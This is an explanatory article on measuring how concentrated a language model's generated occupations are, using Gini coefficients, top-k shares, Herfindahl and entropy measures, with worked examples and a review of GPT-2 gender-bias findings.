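# Measuring how concentrated a language model's job outputs are: Gini coefficients and top-k occupation shares

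## What does it mean for a model's job outputs to be concentrated?

A generative language model is a program that continues a piece of text. If it is asked for a woman's occupation several times, it may answer "nurse" once and "teacher" the next time. Over a few thousand repetitions, the answers form a distribution of jobs, some common and many rare. The distribution is concentrated when a few jobs make up most of the answers, whatever those jobs are.

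Researchers summarise concentration with two measures. The top-k share is the fraction of outputs that go to the k most common jobs, so a top-5 share of 40% means that five jobs account for 40% of the outputs. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, runs from 0, when all the counted jobs are equally frequent, to nearly 1, when one job accounts for every output. Neither measure depends on which jobs are most common, so replacing every "nurse" in the data with "astronaut" would change neither, provided "astronaut" did not already appear. *Bias Out-of-the-Box* (Kirk, Jun and colleagues, 2021) applied these measures to the jobs that GPT-2, a text generator OpenAI released in 2019, gives to women and men.

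### From one prompt to a distribution of jobs

A language model, in the technical sense that Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the term, is a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. For any stretch of text it assigns a probability to each possible next word. In their textbook example the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model puts 0.44 on "all", 0.33 on "the", 0.15 on "your" and 0.08 on "that". To generate text, the computer draws a random number and picks a word according to those probabilities, so that "all" comes up about 44 times in a hundred. It then adds the chosen word to the text, works out a fresh set of probabilities and draws again. (The units are strictly tokens, meaning words or pieces of words, so one job title may take several draws.)

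Now suppose the text is "The woman works as a". Most of the likely continuations are job titles. If the model gives "nurse" a probability of 0.1, about 100 of 1,000 runs will return "nurse". Repeating the prompt therefore lets users of a finished product estimate probabilities they usually cannot inspect. The results also depend on decoding settings such as temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each word is sampled.

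The model learns these probabilities from its training text. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a sentence that begins "The professor said that he". A model trained on many such sentences might learn to associate professors only with male pronouns. It can learn to associate women with particular jobs in the same way.

### Three ways of asking

The unfinished sentence is the oldest of the common formats. Kirk and colleagues used "The woman works as a ..." and "The man works as a ...". In some runs they added a word for ethnicity, religion, sexuality or political affiliation before "woman" or "man", and in others they replaced "The woman" or "The man" with a first name. The format suited GPT-2, which continued text but had not been trained as an assistant. Few completions other than a job fit the sentence, so the outputs are fairly easy to count.

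In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) had four chat models write profiles of people, including their occupation, politics, religion, sexual orientation and social class. Some prompts stated the person's group, as in "Hispanic male", and others hinted at it through a name such as Jose. The most common job in the profiles from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini was graphic designer (47.6%) when the prompt gave a male name, but teacher (54%) when the prompt stated that the person was male.

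Stories are the least constrained format. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, sent "Write a story" and four close variants, none of which mentioned any group, to four current models 1,000 times each, and collected 20,000 stories. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, fixed one attribute of the main character, such as gender or religion, and one situation, such as going to a job interview. They used three other language models to extract the character's remaining attributes, including professional field, from each story of about 200 words. The drawback of the format is that jobs have to be extracted from the text, and a story may never mention one. Hamilton and Mimno found a profession in only 15,807 of their 20,000 stories.

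People do ask chatbots for stories, but seldom in four words. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), a study of logged conversations, reports that the median length of a user's first request for fiction was 103 words. One user specified the two main characters' home towns and their jobs, a news editor and a journalist. When the user supplies the jobs, there is no occupation output to count. A figure from a bare prompt describes the jobs a model chooses when the user doesn't specify them, and it may not carry over to such detailed requests.

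### Jobs given a group, and groups given a job

The same data can be used to answer two different questions, and published findings are easy to misread if you confuse the two questions. The table below converts some of Wang and colleagues' percentages into counts for 50 profiles of men and 50 of women, which GPT-4o mini generated from prompts that stated the gender.

| Job in the profile | Men | Women | Both |
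|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 27 | 2 | 29 |
| Environmental scientist | 0 | 22 | 22 |
| Graphic designer | 9 | 12 | 21 |
| Social worker | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| All other jobs | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Each column shows the distribution of jobs within one group. Of the 50 men, 27 are teachers, a top-1 share of 54%. The 12 men under "all other jobs" are all software engineers, so four job titles cover every man in the sample. The women's top-1 share is 44%, and their four most common jobs cover 88% of them. By both measures, the men's jobs are more concentrated.

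Each row shows how the profiles given one job are divided between the groups. Of the 29 teachers, 27 are men, or 93%. Unlike the column figure of 54%, this share has the weakness of depending on how many profiles of each group the researchers requested. If they had requested 500 women instead of 50 and the model had still made 4% of them teachers, there would be 20 female teachers, and the men's share of the row would fall from 93% to 57% with no change in the model.

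Researchers studying the row question often avoid this by specifying the job in the prompt but not the person. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) asked ten models for the opening of a story about a character with a given occupation, 75 times for each of 106 occupations, and inferred the character's gender from the name. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, and men did so in 5. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 1.5 million profiles of workers in 41 occupations from four models. One of its measures is the "top-1 demographic share", the proportion of an occupation's profiles that have its most common gender or race.

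Gini coefficients and top-k occupation shares measure how narrow a range of jobs a model gives to one group. They don't measure the gender split within a job, although the top-1 share of jobs is easy to confuse with one gender's share of a job. A model could make every nurse a woman and still give women five hundred different occupations. It could also make everybody a teacher, in which case jobs would be as concentrated as possible even if the teachers were split evenly by gender.

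### Concentration is not the same as stereotyping

An output is stereotyped when the job depends on the person's group in the way a social stereotype predicts. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) describes a stereotyping statement as one that presents the members of a group as similar to one another and different from members of other groups, and presents the trait in question as a mark of really belonging. Flattering generalisations count as well as hostile ones.

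A concentration figure captures at most the first of those parts. A top-1 share of 44% for women means that many of the generated women resemble one another. It contains no information about men. To find a difference between groups one has to compare columns, and Le Jeune and colleagues use a ratio called lift to do it:

lift = (share of the group's outputs with this job) ÷ (share of all outputs with this job)

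A lift of 1 means the job is as common in the group as it is overall. In the table above, teachers make up 54% of the men and 29% of everyone, which gives men a lift of about 1.9 for teaching. Women have a lift of 44 ÷ 22 = 2 for environmental science, the highest value possible with two groups of equal size. So the jobs in this sample depend heavily on gender.

Only some of these differences follow a stereotype. The surplus of female social workers and male software engineers does, but the two largest differences do not, since teaching is not usually seen as men's work or environmental science as women's. Identifying a stereotype takes human judgement, so Le Jeune and colleagues asked 247 people in Britain to rate whether each association in the stories reinforced a harmful one. By their ratings, about 15% of the associations did. Dependence on group membership was much more common than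 harmful stereotyping, at least by the researchers' fairly strict threshold.

Outputs can also be concentrated when the prompt doesn't mention a group. The word "keeper", typically of a lighthouse, appeared as a profession in 48.1% of Hamilton and Mimno's stories, although the prompts described nobody. The next most frequent professions, including clockmaker, baker and librarian, each appeared in under 7%. Concentration can also occur in tasks that don't involve people. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked the chat model GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100 and got 42 in 78% of 200 calls. A model this repetitive with numbers may well also repeat the same jobs for women, for reasons unrelated to gender.

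Concentration might be a sign of stereotyping because a stereotype is a narrow picture of a group, and a model that had absorbed one would tend to put much of its probability on the few jobs in that picture. If text about women mostly mentions nurses, maids and secretaries, the model should produce those titles much more often than others. We would then expect its outputs to be more concentrated for women than for men under otherwise identical prompts. Kirk and colleagues reasoned similarly when they identified GPT-2's bias as the rate at which it gave women a small set of jobs, rather than the jobs themselves.

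Low concentration is also weak evidence that a model avoids stereotypes. A model could spread women evenly over thirty caring and clerical jobs and men evenly over thirty trades. Each group would have a Gini coefficient of 0 across its own thirty jobs, but the outputs would be thoroughly stereotyped.

### Why anyone measures it

Research on the social effects of language technology commonly distinguishes two kinds of harm, which *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) sets out in a survey of 146 papers. An allocational harm occurs when an automated system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between social groups. A representational harm, such as stereotyping, occurs when a system shows some groups less favourably than others, demeans them or fails to recognise that they exist.

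A narrow set of jobs bears most directly on representation. If generated women are nearly always waitresses and nurses, the text gives a poor picture of what women do. Kirk and colleagues also considered allocation, since repeatedly linking a group to a few occupations might shape expectations in hiring. Showing that effect requires separate evidence, because a top-5 share includes no data on hiring decisions. Blodgett and colleagues found a similar gap in the papers they surveyed: 30 gave allocational harm as a motive, and only 4 proposed a technique that measured or reduced it.

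Fazelpour and Magnani (2025), in *Aspirational Affordances of AI*, argue for treating aspirational harm as a separate category. People draw on shared images and stories when they imagine what they might become, and if these are distorted or too few, people can overlook possibilities that are open to them. They think AI systems deserve particular attention because people now use them for life coaching and job applications, in private exchanges that adapt to the individual and that nobody else can review. But they also note that, in research on generated portrayals, statistical disparities did not reliably predict what readers came to believe, which depended on who the readers were and what they thought before. Concentration figures can show what a model presents to people, but finding out how it affects them requires other kinds of study.

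Concentration matters more in practice than it did in 2021 because models now write much of the material in which invented people appear. van der Linden and colleagues note that design research, product development and creative writing already use generated text about people. Models also give career advice, and Chen and colleagues cite earlier work on demographic bias in job recommendations from ChatGPT and Llama. At the rates in the table above, a design team that asked GPT-4o mini for twenty profiles of men could expect about eleven teachers and might notice the repetition. Someone who asked for one profile and got a plausible teacher would have no way to tell that many other people had been given a teacher too.

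## How are the Gini coefficient and top-k shares calculated?

Every measure of concentration is calculated from the number of times each job title occurs. Suppose a model completes "The woman works as a" 100 times, with "nurse" 40 times, "teacher" 30, "waitress" 15, "secretary" 10 and "clerk" 5. Real samples are much larger and include many rare titles.

Before counting, researchers have to decide which titles refer to the same job. Kirk and colleagues merged "nurse" with "nurse practitioner" but kept "waiter" and "waitress" apart because those words imply a gender. When a sentence gave someone two jobs, they counted both. Such choices affect all the measures below and can shift the Gini coefficient in an unexpected direction.

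### Top-k shares

In the example, the top-1 share is 40 ÷ 100 = 40%, the top-2 share is (40 + 30) ÷ 100 = 70% and the top-3 share is 85%. (Engineers also use "top-k" for a decoding setting that limits which next tokens the model may pick. It has nothing to do with this measure.)

A top-k share is easy to interpret, but it ignores how the outputs are spread within the top k jobs and among the rest. For example, the top-5 share is 40% both when five jobs have 8% each and when one job has 36% and four have 1% each, although most people would call the second case far more concentrated. The choice of k also matters, since the top-5 share is always 100% when the list has only five jobs.

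One can also count how many jobs it takes to reach a fixed share of the outputs. Nurses account for 40% of the outputs and adding teachers brings the total to 70%, so it takes two jobs to reach 50%. It takes four to reach 90%. Kirk and colleagues reported the number of jobs needed to reach 50% and 90% for GPT-2. Unlike with a top-k share, a smaller number means higher concentration. These counts are rather coarse when the list is short. For example, the nurses' share could rise from 40% to 49% and it would still take two jobs to reach half the outputs.

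### From the Lorenz curve to the Gini coefficient

The Lorenz curve, which the economist Max Lorenz introduced in 1905, covers the whole list of jobs, starting with the rarest. Our World in Data's *What is the Gini coefficient* explains the curve with a country where the poorest 20% of people earn 5% of the income. For occupation outputs, jobs replace people and outputs replace income. In the five-job example, the rarest 20% of jobs (clerk) account for 5% of outputs, and the rarest 40% (clerk and secretary) account for 15%. The remaining points on the curve are 30%, 60% and 100%.

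If all five jobs were equally frequent, the curve would be a straight diagonal line. The further the curve falls below the diagonal, the more concentrated the outputs are. The Gini coefficient is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the area under the diagonal. The area under the diagonal is 0.5 and the area under this curve is 0.32, so G = (0.5 − 0.32) ÷ 0.5 = 0.36.

In practice nobody needs to measure areas. Kirk and colleagues give an equivalent formula that uses only the sorted counts:

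G = Σ (2i − n − 1)xᵢ ÷ (n Σ xᵢ)

Here n is the number of jobs, and xᵢ is the count of the job at rank i, with jobs ranked from rarest to most common. With five jobs, the weight 2i − n − 1 is 2i − 6.

| Rank | Job | Count | Cumulative share | Weight | Weight × count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clerk | 5 | 5% | −4 | −20 |
| 2 | Secretary | 10 | 15% | −2 | −20 |
| 3 | Waitress | 15 | 30% | 0 | 0 |
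| 4 | Teacher | 30 | 60% | 2 | 60 |
| 5 | Nurse | 40 | 100% | 4 | 160 |

The last column adds up to 180. Dividing by 5 × 100 = 500 gives 0.36, as before. If all the counts were equal, the positive and negative weights would cancel and G would be 0.

Goethals and Rhue (2024), in *One world, one opinion*, who asked three chat models to name the greatest or most famous people in fifteen professions, computed a Gini coefficient over each profession's names with an equivalent formula based on pairs:

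G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| ÷ (2n²μ)

Here μ is the average count, which is 20. If we pick two of the five jobs at random, allowing the same one twice, their counts differ by 14.4 on average. The Gini coefficient is half of 14.4 ÷ 20, which is again 0.36.

The two formulas agree because adding up the differences between all pairs of jobs gives each job's count the weight shown in the table. The job at rank i is at least as common as i − 1 other jobs and at most as common as the remaining n − i. Its count is therefore added i − 1 times and subtracted n − i times, which gives it a net weight of 2i − n − 1.

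Multiplying every count by the same number leaves G unchanged, a property called scale invariance. We can therefore use percentages instead of counts, and a sample of 7,000 outputs with the same job proportions would also give 0.36. Small samples can still bias the estimate, and *On the bias of the Gini estimator* (2025) analyses this bias for several kinds of data. The formula also works for probabilities. *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models* (2025) draws Lorenz curves with probability mass in place of income. Someone with access to a language model's internal probabilities could do this for job titles without sampling any text.

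### How the list of jobs changes the result

If all 100 outputs were "nurse" and the other four jobs stayed on the list with a count of zero, only the top rank would contribute to the sum. Its weight is n − 1, so G would be (n − 1) ÷ n, the highest value it can reach. This maximum is 0.8 for five jobs and 0.99 for a hundred. *Headphones on the wire* (2017) therefore divides G by its maximum when there are few categories, which would change the 0.36 in our example to 0.45.

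The Gini coefficient is very different if the list contains only the jobs that occurred. If a model answered "nurse" every time, the list would have one job and the coefficient would be (1 − 1) ÷ 1 = 0, the same as for a perfectly even spread. The top-1 share would be 100% with either list.

The same problem occurs in less extreme cases. If we add five jobs that the model never produced to the original five, perhaps because they appear on an official list of occupations, the top-k shares stay the same, but G rises from 0.36 to 0.68.

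We can work out this effect exactly. Let m be the number of jobs the model produced and n the number on the longer list. The n − m unused jobs take the lowest ranks and add nothing to the sum, because their counts are zero. They do push every other job up by n − m ranks. A job that had rank j now has rank j + n − m, and its weight becomes

2(j + n − m) − n − 1 = (2j − m − 1) + (n − m)

The first part is the old weight. Summed over all the jobs, the old weights give mG times the total number of outputs, and the additions give n − m times that total. Dividing by n times the total gives the new coefficient:

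G′ = (mG + n − m) ÷ n = 1 − (m/n)(1 − G)

In the example, G′ = 1 − (5/10)(1 − 0.36) = 0.68.

*Semiparametric inference on Gini indices of two semicontinuous populations* (Yuan, Li and Wu, 2021) derives a formula for data with many zeros, which reduces to the same rule. In one of its datasets, on hospital charges, most patients with uncomplicated hypertension had no costs because they had no hospital stay. Those zeros belong to real patients, whereas the number of zeros in a job distribution depends on which list of occupations the researcher uses. Even for incomes there is more than one convention, and the World Bank's *Metadata Glossary* has a separate entry for a Gini coefficient that excludes zero incomes.

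The Gini coefficient can never be lower than the proportion of zeros on the list. For this reason, Dniestrzański (2015) calls it a kind of "poverty counter" in *Gini index and angle measure as special cases of a wider family*. If a model uses 50 of the 500 jobs on the list equally often, G is exactly 0.90. The length of the list could account for nearly all of that figure, since few people would expect any model to produce all 500 titles for one prompt.

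Leaving out unused jobs only partly solves the problem, because rare jobs affect the Gini coefficient almost as much as unused ones. Suppose the model runs five more times and returns a different new job each time. Its outputs are now more varied, and its top-1 share falls from 40% to 38%. But its Gini coefficient rises from 0.36 to 0.62, because half the jobs on the list now have only one output each. A long tail of rare jobs helps explain why Kirk and colleagues' coefficients for GPT-2 are all above 0.92, higher than any country's income Gini.

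Merging titles has the reverse effect. If we combine the 10 secretaries and 5 clerks into 15 office workers, the outputs cover fewer jobs, yet G falls to 0.225. A Gini coefficient is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many jobs were on the list, and two coefficients are hard to compare if the lists differ. The simplest way to compare women with men is to use one list for both, with a zero for any job that a group did not receive. Even then, the length of the list affects both coefficients.

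### When Lorenz curves cross

Even with a shared list of jobs, we can't always say which distribution is more concentrated. Suppose two models each produce 100 outputs over the same five jobs. Model A's counts are 40, 15, 15, 15 and 15, and model B's are 25, 25, 25, 25 and 0. Both have a Gini coefficient of 0.20, but model A's top-1 share is 40% and model B's is 25%. The points on their Lorenz curves show why.

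| Rarest jobs, as a share of the list | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: share of outputs | 15% | 30% | 45% | 60% | 100% |
| Model B: share of outputs | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |

Model A's curve is higher than model B's over the first half of the list and lower over the second half. Model A departs from an even spread by overusing one job, and model B by never using one. The areas between each curve and the diagonal happen to be equal. Choosing a different k can reverse the models' ranking by top-k share. Model A has the higher top-1 and top-2 shares, while model B has the higher top-3 share (75% against 70%).

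*Singularities in Bayesian Inference* (2025) gives the formal condition for an unambiguous ranking, which is that one Lorenz curve lies on or below the other at every point. Statisticians call this Lorenz ordering or Lorenz dominance. It is only a partial ordering, so some pairs of distributions, including those of model A and model B, have no unambiguous ranking.

When one curve does lie below the other throughout, the choice of measure matters much less. According to *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, inequality measures then agree if they have four basic properties. For job outputs, the properties mean roughly that:

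- it makes no difference which job has which count;
- copying the whole list, so that every count appears twice, changes nothing;
- multiplying all the counts by the same number changes nothing;
- moving outputs from a common job to a rarer one, without reversing their order, never increases measured concentration.

If the two groups have the same list of jobs, the group with the lower curve also has an equal or higher top-k share for every k.

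Inequality indices also disagree outside artificial cases like models A and B. *A Unified Approach* compares two sets of six incomes with the same mean. The first set is slightly more unequal by the Gini coefficient (0.282 against 0.280) but less unequal by the Atkinson measure, another inequality index (0.127 against 0.132). In *The Welfare Approach to Measuring Inequality*, Winship and Schwartz complained that most sociologists picked a single index on the mistaken assumption that any other would give the same ranking.

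Two equal Gini coefficients can also become unequal when the same value is added to both sets of data. Dniestrzański gives the example of 1, 4, 5 and 2, 2, 6, which both have a coefficient of about 0.27. Adding another 2 to each set raises the first coefficient to 0.29 and lowers the second to 0.25. If these values were job counts, two groups with equal coefficients would no longer be equal after each gained a new job that appeared twice.

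Economists have proposed additional statistics for such cases. *The Census and the Second Law* (2017) says the Lorenz asymmetry coefficient commonly supplements the Gini coefficient, and *The Gompertz-Zipf city size distribution and urban allometry* (2026) mentions the Kolkata index and the Zanardi coefficient. *More on the measurement of inequality* (Atkinson, 2008, written in 1973) uses a further mathematical condition to examine what one can still conclude about incomes when the curves cross.

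For job outputs, the top-1 share is probably the most useful supplement, because readers can understand it without training and it immediately shows a difference between models A and B. Which model is better depends on whether an overused job is worse than a missing one. Someone worried that readers will keep encountering fictional nurses should care more about model A's 40%, while someone checking whether women ever appear as engineers should care more about the job model B leaves out.

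### The Herfindahl index, Shannon entropy and the effective number of jobs

The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market, is the sum of the squared shares:

Herfindahl index = Σ pᵢ²

For the original example, the index is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.15² + 0.1² + 0.05² = 0.285. This means that two outputs drawn at random with replacement will name the same job 28.5% of the time. The index is 1 when every output names the same job and 1/n when n jobs are equally frequent. Because the shares are squared, the index depends mostly on the common jobs and very little on rare ones. Adding unused jobs to the list doesn't change it, since their shares are zero.

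Shannon entropy, from information theory, measures how unpredictable the next output is:

Shannon entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Higher entropy means lower concentration. The example has an entropy of 2.01 bits, about the same as four equally frequent jobs would have. Their entropy would be exactly 2 bits, because it takes two yes-or-no questions to identify one of four equally likely answers. Jobs with a count of zero don't affect entropy either.

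The Herfindahl index and entropy are easier to interpret when converted to an effective number of jobs, which is the number of equally frequent jobs that would give the same score. For the five jobs in the example, the Herfindahl index of 0.285 converts to 1 ÷ 0.285, or about 3.5 jobs. The entropy of 2.01 bits converts to 2 raised to the power 2.01, or about 4.0 jobs.

The two answers differ because they give different weight to rare jobs. The ecologist Mark Hill showed in 1973 that both belong to one family, now called Hill numbers:

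effective number of order q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

The choice of q determines how much rare jobs count. At q = 0, the formula counts the jobs that occurred, which gives 5. As q approaches 1, the formula approaches the entropy version, and at q = 2 it is the Herfindahl version. As q grows without limit, only the most common job matters, and the effective number approaches 1 divided by the top-1 share, or 2.5.

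| Outputs per job | Top-1 share | Gini | Herfindahl | Effective jobs (Herfindahl) | Effective jobs (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 30, 15, 10, 5 | 40% | 0.36 | 0.285 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 40, 30, 15, 10, 5 and five zeros | 40% | 0.68 | 0.285 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 40, 30, 15, 10, 5 and five ones | 38% | 0.62 | 0.259 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Model A: 40, 15, 15, 15, 15 | 40% | 0.20 | 0.250 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Model B: 25, 25, 25, 25, 0 | 25% | 0.20 | 0.250 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

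In the third row, the model adds five rare jobs and both effective numbers rise, as they should if the aim is to measure variety. The Gini coefficient also rises, which suggests less variety. The effective number is therefore usually the safer summary for open-ended prompts with a long tail of titles, but it doesn't resolve every case. The Herfindahl index gives models A and B the same value, as the Gini coefficient does, while model A is more diverse by entropy despite its higher top-1 share.

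None of these measures compares two groups job by job, so studies of segregation use other statistics, such as the dissimilarity index.

The Gini coefficient is easily confused with two measures that have similar names. Ecologists use the Gini–Simpson index, which is 1 minus the Herfindahl index, or 0.715 in the example. Machine learning uses the same formula under the name "Gini impurity" to measure how mixed the categories in a group are when building decision trees. Both increase with diversity, whereas the Gini coefficient increases with concentration. With five equally frequent jobs, the Gini coefficient is 0 and the Gini–Simpson index is 0.8. If five jobs are listed but one accounts for every output, the Gini coefficient is 0.8 and the Gini–Simpson index is 0, so "a Gini of 0.8" is ambiguous when a paper reports it without a formula.

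### Fewer items, spread more evenly

Researchers who audit commercial chatbots face the same choice of measures. In *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin (2026) proposes a protocol for asking a model the same question repeatedly and counting the brands it recommends. He reanalyses about 190,000 observations from five earlier studies, in which researchers repeated each prompt 5 to 40 times. In one of these studies, *Gender Bias in Large Language Model Brand Recommendations*, researchers asked three models for gift ideas for people such as a husband, wife, son or daughter. The models named 28% to 61% fewer brands for female recipients than for male recipients when the prompt mentioned Christmas, but more for female recipients when it mentioned Valentine's Day.

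Żatuchin describes a case in which prompts about women produced fewer brands but distributed them more evenly. The figures are 0.464 for the number of brands and 1.010 for evenness. These appear to be ratios of the female value to the male one, which would mean that women's recommendations contained less than half as many brands, with mentions spread almost as evenly as in men's. Żatuchin points out that this system would seem approximately fair if judged only by the Gini coefficient, but severely biased if judged only by the number of brands.

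These figures deserve caution. They come from a companion manuscript, and Żatuchin has withdrawn other gender comparisons from the first version of *The Dice Roll Method* because a program had replaced the real data with synthetic data. In the corrected Valentine's Day results, Google's Gemini named an average of 11.3 brands for male recipients and 12.9 for female ones, a difference that chance could easily explain.

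In the same paper, the Gini coefficient and entropy had a correlation of −0.99 across 15 combinations of prompt and model. This is poor evidence that the two measures would agree on job titles, because in ten of the 15 combinations, most of the supposed brands were fragments such as "away" and "ember" that the software had matched, often inside longer words.

This pattern could easily occur with occupations. Suppose a model gives women four jobs, with 25 outputs each, and gives men ten jobs, with 28 outputs for the most common and 8 for each of the others. If the Gini coefficient is calculated over only the jobs each group receives, it is 0 for women and 0.18 for men. The top-1 shares are 25% for women and 28% for men. Both measures make the men's jobs look more concentrated.

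The top-5 share reverses the order, at 100% for women and 60% for men. The effective number of jobs from the Herfindahl index does too, at 4 for women and about 7.4 for men. The Gini coefficient also shows women's jobs as more concentrated once both groups use the same list of ten jobs. The padding formula then gives women 1 − (4/10)(1 − 0) = 0.60, while men stay at 0.18.

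## What did the first study find in GPT-2 and XLNet?

Kirk and colleagues found that GPT-2's job outputs were more concentrated for women than for men. Eight job titles made up half of the outputs for women, compared with sixteen for men.

When Kirk and colleagues published the study in 2021, GPT-2 was two years old and OpenAI had a more capable successor, GPT-3. Developers had to apply for access to GPT-3, but anyone could download GPT-2 from Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. The smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), was the site's most popular text generator, with about 526,000 downloads in May 2021. The researchers wanted to know what non-experts would get from it with the default settings.

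GPT-2 is far behind current models, but its Hugging Face page showed about 10.1 million downloads in one month in 2026. One user or automated system can account for many of those downloads.

### Collecting the jobs

In 2019 Emily Sheng and colleagues gave GPT-2 similar prompts, generated 100 completions for each combination of prompt and group, and scored how positive or negative the text was. Kirk and colleagues later generated 396,000 completions and counted the jobs that appeared in them.

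About half of these came from 28 prompts that stated the person's identity. Two were base cases, "The man works as a" and "The woman works as a". The other 26 added one of four ethnicities, five religions, two sexual orientations or two political affiliations to each gender, as in "The Hispanic woman works as a". Kirk and colleagues ran each prompt 7,000 times, producing 196,000 sentences of at most ten words.

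The other 200,000 sentences came from prompts that replaced the description with a first name. Kirk and colleagues took popular names from Wikipedia's lists for individual countries and grouped them into Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania. They chose 20 male and 20 female names for each region and generated 1,000 sentences for each name.

Kirk and colleagues identified the jobs with the Stanford CoreNLP named-entity recogniser, a program that labels items such as people, places and titles in text. It found no title in 10.6% of the identity sentences and 19.6% of the name sentences, so those sentences dropped out of the data. The titles it missed included "volunteer" and "consultant-development worker". The researchers also removed 2,000 sentences in which the recogniser returned "Princess" as a job, because Princess was one of the African first names.

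The losses were broadly similar for women and men, so they are unlikely to have caused the difference between the two groups. They may have made both groups' jobs look somewhat more concentrated than they were, because the recogniser probably missed unusual job titles more often than common ones.

Kirk and colleagues counted "waiter" and "waitress" as separate jobs. They also separated "salesman" from "salesperson" and "assistant professor" from "professor". They did the same with "maid", "housekeeper" and "cleaner", and with "security guard", "guard" and "bouncer". Combining the titles in each set would have raised the top-5 share for both women and men.

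More recent work can use a language model for this step. *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (2025) used one to sort job titles into 22 categories from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, and people chose the same category for 87.6% of a sample of 250 titles. This method handles unusual wording better, but a concentration figure for 22 broad categories isn't comparable with one for hundreds of separate titles.

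### Women's jobs were more concentrated than men's

The table gives the five most common jobs that GPT-2 returned for the two base prompts.

| Rank | Women | Share | Men | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Waitress | 14% | Security guard | 8% |
| 2 | Nurse | 11% | Manager | 5% |
| 3 | Maid | 6% | Waiter | 4% |
| 4 | Receptionist | 5% | Janitor | 4% |
| 5 | Teacher | 5% | Mechanic | 3% |
| | Top-5 share | 41% | Top-5 share | 24% |

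Waitresses and nurses together make up 25% of the women, while the top five jobs together make up slightly less than 25% of the men. The difference is much too large to be chance. With over 6,000 usable sentences for each gender, random variation would typically move a share of 14% by about half a percentage point.

The missing sentences can't explain the gap between women and men either. If the recogniser missed 10.6% of the sentences for each gender, and none of those contained a top-five job, the true top-5 shares would still be about 37% for women and 21% for men.

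Women's jobs are more concentrated both at the very top of the ranking and much further down. It takes 43 jobs to cover 90% of the outputs for women and 66 for men.

The Gini coefficient is higher for women (0.951) than for men (0.933), meaning that the jobs generated for women are more concentrated. The difference looks small, whether given as 0.018 or, as Kirk and colleagues also express it, as a women's coefficient that is 101.93% of the men's. But both coefficients are so close to the maximum of 1 that they have little room to differ.

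The distance from 1 is more informative. If a model spreads its outputs evenly over some of the jobs on a list and never uses the rest, the padding formula from the previous section reduces to

1 − G = (number of jobs used) ÷ (number of jobs on the list)

The Gini coefficient for men is 0.933, the same as for an even spread over 6.7% of the job list (1 − 0.933 = 0.067). For women, the equivalent share is 4.9%. On a list of 1,000 titles, that would be 67 jobs for men and 49 for women, or about 27% fewer.

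This calculation assumes that both coefficients use the same list of titles. If each used only the titles that its own group received, the 27% could be too high or too low. The top-k shares and the numbers of jobs needed to reach 50% and 90% don't have this problem, and they all show higher concentration for women.

### Adding ethnicity, religion, sexuality or politics

Kirk and colleagues were particularly interested in intersections of gender with another characteristic. They reported one Gini coefficient per gender for each type of characteristic. The top-5 shares below are sums of the rounded job shares they published. A range covers the groups within a row, such as the four ethnicities.

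| Change to the prompt | Gini, men | Gini, women | Top-5 share, men | Top-5 share, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.933 | 0.951 | 24% | 41% |
| Ethnicity added | 0.939 | 0.956 | 25–33% | 42–48% |
| Religion added | 0.929 | 0.956 | 22–32% | 44–48% |
| Sexuality added | 0.935 | 0.958 | 23–27% | 42–44% |
| Politics added | 0.942 | 0.951 | 30–37% | 37% |
| First name used instead | – | – | 32–35% | 29–31% |

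Every coefficient for women is higher than every coefficient for men. The gap is widest for religion, where the women's coefficient is 38% closer to 1 than the men's, and narrowest for politics, where it is 16% closer.

Kirk and colleagues concluded that women's jobs especially lacked variety when gender was combined with another attribute. The Gini coefficients support this only weakly. Adding ethnicity, religion or sexuality raises the women's coefficient from 0.951 to between 0.956 and 0.958, and adding politics leaves it unchanged. The gap between women and men is wider for religion partly because the men's coefficient is lower.

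The women's most common jobs also changed little from group to group. "Waitress" was in the top five for every group of women described by identity, and it was the most common job for all but Buddhist and Hindu women. The men's jobs varied more. Buddhist men were most often teachers, and 4% were monks. The top four jobs for liberal men were writer, journalist, lawyer and consultant, which were common enough to bring their top-5 share to 37%, the same as for liberal women.

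Kirk and colleagues fitted 262 logistic regressions to separate the effect of gender from that of the other characteristics. Each estimated how the words in the prompt changed the probability of a particular job. The word "woman" had a statistically significant effect in 59% to 71% of the regressions, depending on the type of characteristic. The interaction terms, which measure whether a word such as "Hispanic" has a different effect for women than for men, were significant in roughly a third.

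In these data, gender mattered much more than its interactions with ethnicity, religion, sexuality or politics. Adding gender improved the fit, measured by pseudo-R², by 3.3 percentage points on average, and adding the interactions improved it by only another 0.4 points. The improvement in fit is a better guide to importance than statistical significance, because with thousands of outputs per prompt, even a small effect can be significant.

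### First names removed the gap

In the last row of the table, where the prompts contained a first name, the men's top-5 share was 2 to 4 percentage points higher than the women's in all five regions. Rounding could account for some of that difference, and the Lorenz curves for women and men are nearly identical. The finding that GPT-2 gave women a narrower range of jobs therefore applies to prompts with the word "woman", but not to prompts with a woman's name.

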